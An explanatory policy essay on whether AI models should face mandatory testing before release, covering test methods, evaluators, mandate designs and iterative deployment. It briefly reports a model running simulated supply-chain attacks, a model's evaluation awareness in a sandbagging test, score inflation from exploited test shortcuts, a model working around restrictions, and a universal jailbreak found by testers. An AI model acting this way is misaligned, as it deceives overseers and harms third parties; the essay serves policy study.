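# Mandatory Testing of AI Models Before Release When Developers Do Not Fully Know What the Models Can Do

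## What testing before release involves and what a mandate could require

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its developer offers it to customers or the public. Testers of the most capable models mainly check whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out serious attacks on computer networks, or do AI research on its own. The US federal government takes part in this testing through voluntary agreements with developers. Proposals to make testing compulsory face a difficulty because developers do not fully know what their own models can do.

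Developers do not fully know what their models can do because the models' abilities come from training. In ordinary software, a programmer writes each function, so somebody at the company knows it exists. A large language model is trained by an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well and then, in later rounds, until it does well at tasks such as writing code. The model may become able to find security flaws as part of its general skill at code, without anyone writing a routine for it. Inspecting the numbers does not yet reliably show whether a model has this ability, so somebody has to give it a program and see whether it finds the flaws.

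Developers can estimate what a new model can do by extrapolating from earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice from an association of AI developers, says this works while a model is far from any dangerous level. It becomes less reliable as the model gets close, when a small gain on a test may correspond to a large gain in the capability that matters. The uncertainty can last even after a model is available to test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, when OpenAI could already run and test a version of its Astra model, the company said only that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the level its rules call Critical. OpenAI resolved the question on 1 September, after further tests. Its *Path to Astra* reported that, with the right tools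 and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### Terms

A capability is something a model can do when someone tries competently to make it do so. One example is finding software flaws, which are easy to count. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model the company built for security work, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high in severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. An attacker with the same model could have used the same flaws, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that firms also weigh the benefit to defenders when they judge a cyber capability.

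Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted or in ordinary use. One model may be very good at breaking into computer systems but never do it unless a user asks, while another may break into one during a routine task because that is the quickest way to finish. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The 29.2% figure measures capability if the testers told the model to attack, and propensity if they gave it some other task.

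A misuse pathway is the series of steps by which a person uses a model's capability to cause harm. For example, a criminal might open an account, have the model find a flaw in software that hospitals use and write code to exploit it, then run that code against hospitals that have not yet installed the fix. Any of these steps can fail. The same capability can be used in many pathways, which depend on the goals, skills and other tools of people the developer has never met.

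Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account controls. A jailbreak is a way to get around them. It is narrow if it unlocks a few answers and universal if it unlocks a whole field, such as every kind of request about attacking computers.

Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or further training to bring out a model's full capability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, on a simulated computer network. Raising the amount of text the model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks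 the ability or that the tester did not try hard enough. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report a result as a lower bound when scores are still rising.

### The steps of a test

Before any testing, the developer decides what would count as dangerous. OpenAI set out its rules in its 2023 Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have their own. Each company lists capabilities it would consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards.

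Automated task sets usually come next, since they are quick and cheap. In cybersecurity, the standard test is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the tester hides a piece of text in a vulnerable system and the model scores by retrieving it. If a new model does consistently worse than an older one that the developer already judged safe, testing may stop there. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that these exercises cover only limited aspects of real attacks. Scores can also be too high. METR, a private evaluator that measures the length of tasks models can complete, first estimated about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

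Experts then red-team the model, deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Testers can also ask specialists which step defeats most would-be attackers, then check whether the model gets a person past it. The most demanding tests simulate a large part of an attack from beginning to end. Novices attempt it with and without the model, and the difference in their success rates is used to estimate how much the model helps. This evidence is closer to real harm than a benchmark score is, but it takes longer to gather and requires people whose time is scarce. The results can also mislead if specialists misjudge which step is decisive, because a model that fails at that step may still help in a way that nobody tested.

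Testers with the right access run the model with its safeguards off and then with them on. They turn the safeguards off because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and a determined user may get past the refusal. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test, run with cyber safeguards disabled, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers intentionally built in no route for an attacker. Both Astra models solved it. The institute warned that the results do not describe the models as they are available to the public.

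Once the safeguards are back on, the testers try to get past them. When UK AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, this way, they found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They also strengthened the attack by building software that carried the jailbreak from one request to the next. Testing only capabilities or only safeguards is not much use, because a dangerous capability may be tolerable if the safeguards hold, and weak safeguards matter little if the model can't do anything dangerous.

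Outside evaluators, whom the developer does not employ, then test the model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave outside organisations early versions of GPT-5. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested it with and without safeguards, and several others could read the model's written reasoning, where a tester may notice that the model is underperforming on purpose. Some outside evaluators only review the developer's own tests. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to review the method, reasoning that few organisations could repeat so large an experiment. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of review from assessments in which the outsiders choose their own methods. The distinction matters for any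 law because a reviewer who follows the developer's method is likely to miss the same problems.

In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic later released another model in two forms, as it explains in the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block work in high-risk fields, while Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out reviews that a model must go through before staff use it and before outsiders do. In practice, the steps overlap, and developers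 repeat some of them as the model changes.

### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing before release. They have the computing power and know their models best. A small group of private evaluators also tests models, each with its own speciality. They include METR; Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models; and SecureBio, which wrote a widely used test of practical virology. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. These assessors work with limited time and access, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

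Several governments, including those of the UK and the US, have their own testing bodies. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated the agreements they had held since 2024, and that five large US developers now took part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing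 in classified settings.

All of this is voluntary. It is also unclear from the number of assessments what they found or whether any developer changed its plans as a result. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House completed a framework, also voluntary, for testing models' hacking abilities. The White House had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and by November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation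 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its remit is to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The page does not mention propensity as such, apart from a concern with covert behaviour in foreign systems.

### Three possible mandates

People who argue about mandatory testing often have different laws in mind. The mildest, a duty to test, would require a developer only to run certain kinds of tests before release and keep or disclose the results. OpenAI would have easily complied in August 2026, because it had tested Astra and honestly reported the outcome as "cannot rule out". Such a law would mostly affect developers that wanted to skip the tests or keep quiet about them.

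A duty to admit outside evaluators requires more, and its effect would depend largely on its terms. The law would have to settle which version of the model evaluators receive, whether they may switch off the safeguards, how long they have, who selects them and who may stop them from publishing. Private contracts and voluntary agreements now settle these questions, and the Associated Press notes that companies can limit evaluators' access and stop using them. If a statute required outside testing without settling these questions, a developer could comply by giving a friendly firm a brief look at the finished product.

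The third possibility is a duty to pass, or approval regulation, which requires tests and lets a regulator forbid release based on the results. There are at least two possible standards for passing. A law could forbid the release of any model with a certain capability, in which case Astra would have failed by OpenAI's own account. Or it could allow the capability if the safeguards were strong enough, which is closer to how OpenAI treats its Critical level. Astra's result would then depend on how well its safeguards resisted attack. Either standard relies on the tests much more heavily than the milder duties do. Someone who thinks the tests are too unreliable to justify a ban can therefore consistently support a law that requires developers to run them.

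### Three senses of "feasible"

The claim that mandatory testing is not feasible is similarly ambiguous. If it means that nobody could run the tests, it looks false as a general claim, since CAISI alone has done more than 40 assessments. But developers cooperated with those assessments, and a mandatory scheme would also have to work with reluctant developers. The experience of outside evaluators is relevant here, including how much time and access they get and whether there are enough of them.

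It may mean instead that the tests, once run, would not find what matters. The relevant evidence is how closely test results match a model's later behaviour in use, and the record of what testers caught and what users discovered afterwards. For example, when Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions, the model answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, so its good conduct may not carry over to situations it takes to be real.

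The claim may instead mean that no workable rule could act on an uncertain result. Better tests would reduce this problem but not remove it, because some results will always fall near the line. For some weeks in August, OpenAI could say only that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability in Astra. If the law requires the developer to show that the capability is absent, such a model stays unreleased; if it requires the regulator to show that the capability is present, the developer may release it. The better rule depends partly on what legislators can write into a statute and regulators can enforce, and partly on whether anyone can undo a mistaken release. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

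## The view that some capabilities and misuses are found only through broad use

In *Our approach to AI safety*, published in April 2023 shortly after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." The company had spent more than six months making the model safer before release, but said that even extensive research and testing did not let it predict every useful or abusive thing people would do with its models. It therefore released each new system gradually, to a steadily larger group, and adjusted the safeguards in response to what people did. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment.

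In the same post, OpenAI called for regulation to ensure that developers evaluate powerful systems rigorously, and it did not offer this view as an argument against legal requirements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited developers' ignorance when he argued for outside tests in testimony to the US Senate that year. But if some abilities and misuses come to light only when very many people use a model, even a well-run test at release will miss them.

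### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI first tried gradual release with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misuses such as fake news articles, impersonation and phishing, and adds "other applications we can't yet anticipate". In May, the company released a somewhat larger version to everyone and gave the two largest to partners who worked on AI and security. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) described the gaps between stages as time for OpenAI to analyse risks and benefits as it released larger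 models.

OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019. By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72, a small difference that made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had also shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse but acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. The Middlebury finding supports outside testing at least as much as broad use, because it came from a partner with a research question before the last stage of the release.

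GPT-3 provided better evidence. From June 2020, OpenAI let selected developers use the model on its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and cut people off. The company had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018 and had prepared mainly for political disinformation. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it then caught hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuses, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these misuses and had expected others to be rare.

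Watching how customers used GPT-3 also showed OpenAI a flaw in one of its safeguards. The company had capped the length of the model's answers because people running influence operations had in the past written long misleading articles by hand. The cap seemed plausible to people who knew the subject well, but a pilot study showed that it had little effect on violations. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk.

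OpenAI's Aleksander Madry later told a US Senate forum that iterative deployment had driven much of the company's understanding of AI safety. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gave the fullest defence of the policy. OpenAI now expects AI to improve steadily rather than in one sudden jump, which developers could practise for only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. If so, each model resembles the one before, lessons from the current model carry over to the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company acknowledged that it might have to restrict some future models to controlled settings or trusted users.

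In 2026, OpenAI's staff were using a model built to work alone for long periods when it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", but also describes evaluation before deployment as essential. In November OpenAI added that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

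This history shows that OpenAI has learned things from use that it did not learn from its tests. Showing that this will keep happening requires explaining why tests fall short, and there are at least four reasons.

### Numbers

A failure that is rare in each conversation can be common across all of them. Suppose that a model fails in a fixed fraction p of conversations, and that testers hold n independent conversations without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run is the solution of

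(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for small trials in which no patient has the side effect.

Now let testers hold 100,000 conversations with a new model and see no failure. At 95% confidence, the true rate may still be as high as 3 in 100,000. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users according to Simo, in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, so a billion messages a day is a plausible round number for a popular model. If each message carries the same risk as a test conversation, the clean result is compatible with

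(3 / 100,000) × 1,000,000,000 = 30,000 failures a day,

or one about every three seconds. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the testers would need three billion clean conversations.

The 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that testers notice a failure when it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the second point about medicine, advising anyone who reads that a trial found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

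The assumption of independent trials does not hold for real testers or attackers. A skilled tester picks the requests most likely to cause trouble, and so learns more from each than from a random conversation. An attacker who finds a jailbreak can use it a thousand times and post it online, after which the old failure rate no longer applies.

The calculation matters most for propensities and leaks in safeguards, where the worry is how often something happens, and less for capabilities. A tester who is trying to get a model to break into a well-defended network needs to succeed only once to show that the model can do it. Testers would miss a capability because it is rare only if almost no way of prompting the model brought it out.

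### Variety

Users also ask for things that no tester would think of. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a language model accepts input on any subject, so whole areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody asks about them. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on a version of GPT-3 that had extra training for role-play. Players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them a back door to GPT-3. A tester who checked only for problems in fantasy stories would have missed most of what players could do with the game.

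Ganguli and colleagues also had language models use records from Broward County, Florida, to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for that purpose, and the researchers thought nobody should use them for it. They chose the task to illustrate how training a model for general purposes can make unintended harmful uses possible.

Users differ in expertise as well as purpose. Potarazu noted on the news site The American Bazaar in 2026 that a physician may spot a dangerous error in clinical reasoning that a software engineer would miss. Expertise also affects which misuses people find. Testers usually check whether a model can help someone complete a whole task or get past the step that specialists consider hardest. A user with years of experience in a field may already know nearly everything the task requires and need help with only one obscure detail. A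 developer can hire dozens of chemists and security researchers, but its hundreds of millions of users include people with combinations of knowledge and motive that it would not think to recruit for.

### Later improvement

People can find ways to do more with a model after its release, even if its files stay the same. They find better prompts, connect it to tools, write programs that make it plan and check its work, or train it a little further. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared such gains by estimating how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If the improved model performs like one trained with five times the computing power, the gain is 5.

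One team further trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, which took about 0.1% of the computing power of its original training. The model then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, though GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and had taken about twenty times as much computing power to train. The gain, meaning the increase in training computing power that would have improved the results equally, was therefore more than twentyfold on those tests. Telling a model to reason step by step gave a more than ninefold gain on many benchmarks and needed no training, only about ten times as much computing power for each answer. Most of the methods in the review gave more than fivefold gains, and further training usually took under 1% of the original computing power.

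Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. Many of the gains were also confined to one kind of task. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so today's testers already see those gains. The low cost of the improvements still matters, because people who could never afford to train a leading model can afford to improve one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), citing a review of 16 such methods, suggested that policy may need to anticipate their effect. In the UK AISI test, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so a user with a larger budget next year may get further than the testers did.

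### Context

How much harm a model can do depends on what people connect it to. A model that sometimes misreads an instruction is a nuisance in a chat window, but it can send money to the wrong account if a customer gives it access to company payments, and the developer may not know about that access. Davidson and colleagues mention researchers who connected a model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals. A tester would learn little about the risk of that arrangement by asking the model chemistry questions, because the risk also depends on what the equipment can make and who supervises it.

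A model's effects also depend on the people around it. Fortune (2025) quoted an unnamed AI safety researcher as saying that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before deployment. Testers can measure whether one message changes a volunteer's mind, but its effect on an election depends on who sends it, how many people see it and whether they trust the sender. OpenAI had earlier faced a similar problem with GPT-3, when it found that academic benchmarks often ignored the details of use and sometimes relied on multiple-choice questions even though people used the model for writing.

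### What more testing can and cannot do

More testing helps most in estimating how often a model fails. If developers run ten times as many conversations and still find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is ten times lower, and automation makes this affordable up to a point. Developers can also make the tests more like real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI researchers replayed about 1.3 million past conversations through new models. But no team will run enough random conversations to find a failure that happens once in ten billion, so someone has to suspect that failure and test for it to find it before users do.

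Developers can make testing more varied by recruiting testers from more professions, or by letting a few hundred outside partners pursue their own questions, as OpenAI did on a small scale with GPT-2. Each of these steps covers more of what users will try, though no one can know how much remains untested.

Later improvement and context are harder to test for, because some of what a tester would need to know does not exist at release. One developer uses the tools an attacker could find at the time to prepare the version it tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the company's description of this practice at 25% and requested more detail. Even a perfect version of the practice would leave out tools that appear later. Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, which means starting protective measures at a capability level somewhat below the dangerous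 one. The buffer does not require an exact prediction of later improvement, but someone must be able to guess roughly how large it will be. Testers can also imitate the most common ways customers connect a model to other systems, but not the systems customers have yet to build. Testing again after release, whenever a powerful new tool or use appears, would help with both problems.

Broad use can also miss capabilities and misuses, because a developer learns only what its monitoring catches or what users report, and a criminal who succeeds has every reason to keep quiet. If people run the model on their own machines, the developer sees none of that use. In OpenAI's own examples, real tasks revealed what tests had not, but the company did not need to open the model to everyone to find out. Its lessons from GPT-3 came largely from a period when developers had to join a waiting list, and the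 failures of 2026 appeared while a limited number of its own staff were using the model.

### The public as test subject

Even if broad use is the best way to learn, it may be wrong to learn that way. Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, made this objection in a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called gradual iterative deployment the best way to address AI's safety problems. Mizrahi argued that nobody would accept the same policy from a drug company whose medicine had known dangers. A drug company must first show in trials, on volunteers who know the risks, that its product is safe and effective. Mizrahi wanted AI companies to carry the same burden of proof and to begin with informed volunteers in a controlled setting.

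Mizrahi went too far in calling gradual release "utterly empty as a safety measure". OpenAI changed its safeguards because of what it saw people do with GPT-3. But the complaint about consent does not depend on gradual release being useless, because a company may learn a great deal from an experiment on people who never agreed to take part.

The comparison with drugs can also support the other side, because drug regulators accept that trials are incomplete. If no one in a trial of 3,000 patients has liver damage, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, which could mean thousands of cases once millions take the drug. Mizrahi acknowledged that researchers keep studying drugs after approval, and regulators sometimes require it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes one such study, of an inhaled painkiller. The researchers planned for 1,250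 patients so that, if none had liver trouble, they could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 2.4 per thousand. Regulators use the same calculation, known as the rule of three, to assign a frequency to side effects first seen after a drug goes on sale, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Some of a drug's harms appear only in wide use, which is a reason to keep studying it after approval, but regulators have never treated this as a reason to skip the trials. The limits of lab testing are therefore not enough to show that the law should not require AI tests. One possible further argument is that regulators would learn much less from AI trials than from drug trials. A drug has a stated purpose, a dose and an effect on the patient that doctors can measure, while a general-purpose model has none of these. Potarazu doubts that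 any single test could do for a model what a clinical trial does for a drug.

Consent is also more complicated for AI than Mizrahi allows. A volunteer in a drug trial bears most of the risk, but when somebody uses a model to attack a hospital, the risk falls on patients who may never have heard of the model. The attacker's consent as a registered volunteer would not protect them. Using informed volunteers would answer the objection where a model harms its own user, for instance with bad medical advice. For misuse against third parties, the developer would have to choose its early users carefully and monitor them.

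Other critics accept that use is informative but object to the risks. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before resigning in 2026, argued that advanced AI now needs safeguards like those of nuclear power and aviation, as The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports. On this view, learning about models by releasing them made sense when the surprises were spam and offensive fiction, but not once a single surprise could be a disaster. OpenAI replied to Robinson that it holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had earlier argued that society also needs time to adjust to each advance, and that society gets this time only if people can use the models as they improve.

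### Brundage and the lesson of GPT-2

Miles Brundage helped write OpenAI's plan for releasing GPT-2 in stages and its 2022 account of misuse, and he later led the company's policy research. He praised most of the 2025 post but objected to its treatment of GPT-2. OpenAI had presented its caution in 2019 as a product of the old belief in a sudden jump, and had called that caution "outsized" relative to the model's apparent power. The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes an earlier version of the post that used "disproportionate" instead.

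Brundage answered that nobody had based the decision on a belief in sudden jumps. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which is iterative deployment. He granted that releasing the whole model at once would probably have done no harm, but OpenAI could not have known that at the time. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the post made concerns look alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

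OpenAI's version has some merit. Many academic researchers did think in 2019 that the company was exaggerating the danger, some suspected a publicity stunt, and nine months of staged release produced no strong evidence of misuse. The 2025 post also allows for restricting a dangerous model, and the company has since held models back. But Brundage is right that a good outcome does not show that a precaution was unnecessary. Thezvi, who mostly favours iterative deployment at present, adds that OpenAI's critics in 2019 wanted the full model released for download, which nobody could have recalled. Releasing GPT-2 in stages let OpenAI test the theory that it was harmless while the company could still stop.

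The dispute matters beyond GPT-2 because the case for learning from each release depends on how much models change between releases. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's models would differ so little. Ganguli and colleagues had found that overall performance improves smoothly with scale while particular skills can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. Years of watching people use the small versions would not have shown a developer that the largest could do this arithmetic. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because its capabilities had risen so much, and experience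 with earlier models is a poor guide after a step that large.

### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that testing cannot replace use may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that tests before release miss some capabilities and misuses. This is among the best established claims in the field. It follows from the arithmetic of rare failures, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 and with its long-running model supports it. It means that a clean test result does not prove a model is safe. It does not weaken the case for requiring tests, since tests that miss some problems may still catch others.

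The strong claim is that tests miss what matters most. Potarazu comes close to this claim, writing that many of the most important weaknesses appear only after thousands or millions of real interactions, but gives no examples. The surprises that OpenAI described in 2022 are weak support for it because spam and racist role-play, though they did real harm, were far less grave than the weapons and cyberattacks that testers now look for. Broad use reveals frequent and visible problems well, but there is no obvious reason to expect the gravest dangers to be frequent or visible. The long-running model is better evidence because working around restrictions is serious, but limited and monitored use was enough to expose that behavior.

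The strong claim is more plausible about the future of a released model than about its abilities on the day of release. Testers who concentrate on biology and computer attacks may well find what a model can do in those fields with the tools they have, but they cannot find what it will do with tools invented a year later or inside a system its developer has never seen. New dangers could arise there in the same fields they tested. If that happens often, a regulator who approves models based on tests at release will have evidence about only the smaller part of the risk. But this would also be a reason to be wary of broad release, because the public would usually meet the worst problems before the developer did.

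## The view that ignorance is a reason to require outside tests

In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), the head of Anthropic asked the US Senate to make new AI models pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release. He admitted that it was hard to learn everything bad a model could do "without broadly deploying it to users," but still concluded that Congress should require the tests. He wanted Congress to fund research on how to test at the same time, since strict standards mean little if nobody can measure whether a model meets them. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) had called measurement a "prerequisite to effective regulation", which could suggest doing the research first.

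Amodei's main example was a danger that experts had found without wide use of the models. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to check whether its models could help with a biological attack by supplying knowledge that people cannot get from Google or textbooks. The models of 2023 supplied some of it, incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that models might supply all of it within two or three years. He thought it natural for outside parties and government to lead such work where they had special expertise, and he accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.

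Amodei has not held this position steadily. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could have created pointless duties and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic chose to support laws that made developers disclose their tests. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, with a government power to block release. This is close to what he asked for in 2023. His changes of mind make some sense, because a test can help someone who does not know whether a model has a certain dangerous ability but does little for someone who does not know which abilities to worry about.

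### The argument in steps

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave the early statement of this view. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, and included Miles Brundage and Robert Trager, though not every author endorsed every claim. They quoted OpenAI's remark about the limits of the lab, and also Amodei's that "you have to deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of what a model can do. Both remarks served them as evidence that models need regulation. Together with a point about incentives that economists have since worked out in detail, the argument runs as follows:

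1. A new model may have dangerous capabilities that nobody predicted, including its developer.
2. Release puts those capabilities in the hands of people whom regulators cannot control.
3. The developer bears only part of any harm, and gains by releasing early.
4. A developer that tests voluntarily can stop when it likes.
5. So the law should require tests before release, and outsiders should check them.

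Even if the premises are all true, it does not quite follow that outsiders must run the tests. A law could order developers to test their own models and punish them for lying about the results. The case for outside tests also needs a reason to think that outsiders would find or report things that developers would not.

### Capabilities that nobody predicted

Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example of a model gaining a skill its developer did not set out to teach. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and its skill at hacking arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

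Still, anyone who followed the AI Security Institute's test results could have expected a dangerous model before long, without knowing which one it would be. The institute has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, with harder tests each time the models improved. Two years before Mythos, the best models could barely complete beginner's tasks. Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to, which the institute called a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Anderljung and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers disagree over whether particular skills really appear suddenly.

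The premise has better support when a model's behaviour surprises its developers. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos before letting it work more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only after that review, in monitored internal use. The review was not enough, but Anthropic still discovered the behaviours before any public release. A rule requiring a period of monitored internal use might have forced a less careful company to discover them too.

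A modest version of the premise still holds, and it is enough to support the argument. Developers can often see where abilities are heading, but they cannot say in advance which model will cross a given threshold. A stronger premise, that dangers give no warning at all, would weaken the argument because testers would not know where to look.

### How release spreads them

Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a trained one cost far less. Anderljung and colleagues inferred that many more people could misuse such models than could build them. They cite LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered only to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, people had posted its files on several websites.

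The premise is weaker for a model that its developer can still withdraw, and rivals have typically taken a year or two to match a newly announced result. The premise also does not cover theft before release. A thief may take a model during that time, and a test at release would then come too late. This is one reason Anderljung and colleagues, like Amodei in 2023, wanted tests during training as well.

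### What developers stand to gain

If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, though the developer may face bad publicity or a lawsuit. If the developer spends another month testing, it loses a month of sales and perhaps its lead over a rival. A developer can take safety seriously and still test less than the public would want, because it bears the costs of testing that mostly benefits other people.

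Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, put this into a formal model. There are N households, of which μ use an AI product. A user gets a benefit u, expects some harm i² to itself, and so will pay at most u minus the expected value of i². But each household also suffers from other people's use, through fraud or political polarisation for example. In the long run this costs every household φ²μ, where φ² stands for the unknown severity of the effect. The total is

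N × φ²μ,

so each additional user adds Nφ² to society's losses. The price that the user is willing to pay does not reflect those losses, and a developer guided by sales will release some products that society would rather hold back.

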